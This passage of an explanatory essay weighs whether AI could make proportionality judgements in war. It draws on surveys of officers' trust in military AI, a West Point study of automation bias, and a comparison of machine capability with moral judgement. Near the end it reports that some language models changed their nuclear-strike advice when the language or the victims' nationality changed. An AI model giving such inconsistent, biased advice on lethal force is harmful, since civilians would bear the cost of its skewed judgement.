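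The economist Marcel Fafchamps, one of the respondents, anticipated Omand. He suggested that AI could be an opportunity to replace "knee-jerk emotional reaction" with more coherent moral principles. But he also expected that, whatever principle engineers built in, many people would find it unacceptable in some situations. The strike on the apartment block might be one of those situations.

### What officers say they would trust

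Surveys of military officers show how likely they are to use AI, and on what conditions. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated their trust in a new AI technology, from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), in nine versions of a fictional war in which the Army used it against a powerful enemy. The versions varied in nine ways, including the technology's purpose, precision and regulator, and the number of civilian deaths.

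Average trust was about 3.8 when the technology had the highest precision and 3.4 when its precision was moderate. Officers trusted AI more for gathering intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes. They also trusted it more when it was not fully autonomous and was subject to international regulation. They seem to have judged AI case by case and not to have been especially hostile to it.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. This definition is sensible for predicting whether officers will adopt a system, but it is little help in assessing moral judgement, since a system can reliably carry out a bad rule.

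Finnish officers appear to have become keener on AI in a short time. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 students on Finland's general staff course in 2023 and 2025, 69 per cent of those invited. They asked for responses to the statement that AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025, most responses favoured using AI as widely as possible, and officers argued that limits would only give an adversary the advantage, though they still wanted people involved in decisions.

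Another statement was that advanced AI could "independently manage precisely defined and limited military operations", including by giving soldiers orders. Many officers objected that a human should always be responsible for lethal force. Some thought a machine could give the order just as well when there was practically no alternative. That exception makes sense, but it covers cases that leave hardly anything to judge.

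The survey told officers to assume that each proposal was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two of the main reasons an officer might object. Turunen and Keinonen conclude that a small nation should not insist on "moral superiority" if this gives its enemy a significant advantage, an argument for using the systems even if they judge badly.

Omand's proposal depends on people supervising such systems well, and some evidence on this is encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, the same aircraft identification task that Horowitz and Kahn had given to the public. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Military training or lessons about AI may have helped them, but Kahn and colleagues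 say they can't prove that training made the difference. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small amount of course credit, and no lives were at stake.

Kahn and colleagues also cite evidence that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds in war, the supervisor in Omand's plan may become less likely to notice a mistake as the machine improves. Better software would still be worth having because it would make fewer mistakes, but the supervisor would add less protection than the plan assumes.

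### Predicting capability and predicting judgement

Predictions about what machines cannot do may quickly go out of date. In 2014 Omand and Wheeler wrote that the prospect of weapons that could tell soldiers from civilians led deeper into "the realms of science-fiction". Language models can now discuss a battlefield scene that no programmer described in advance.

This is evidence against claims that a machine will never be able to do something, and it makes Omand's change of mind look sensible. Some of the 2014 commission's doubts, such as whether software could identify objects and people well enough, are about capability, and more data and better sensors may resolve them.

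Better capability is much weaker evidence that machines will judge well. A photograph either shows a truck or it doesn't, so engineers can train a model on millions of labelled photographs. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers about how many civilian deaths a command post is worth. The most relevant recent tests are also discouraging, since some models changed their advice about nuclear strikes when researchers changed the language or the potential victims' nationality. Nalin and Tripodi predict that machines may one day make ethical decisions that resemble human ones. Even if they are right, that resemblance would not show that a decision was correct, because the officers and academics who study proportionality disagree with one another.

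Omand's prediction is hard to score because he gave neither a date nor a measure for it. Forecasters could put a probability on a more specific claim, for example that by 2030 an autonomous system in simulated city fighting will attack fewer civilians than experienced officers do under the same rules, while achieving as much of the mission. They would first have to choose the scenarios and decide how many civilian deaths the mission was worth.
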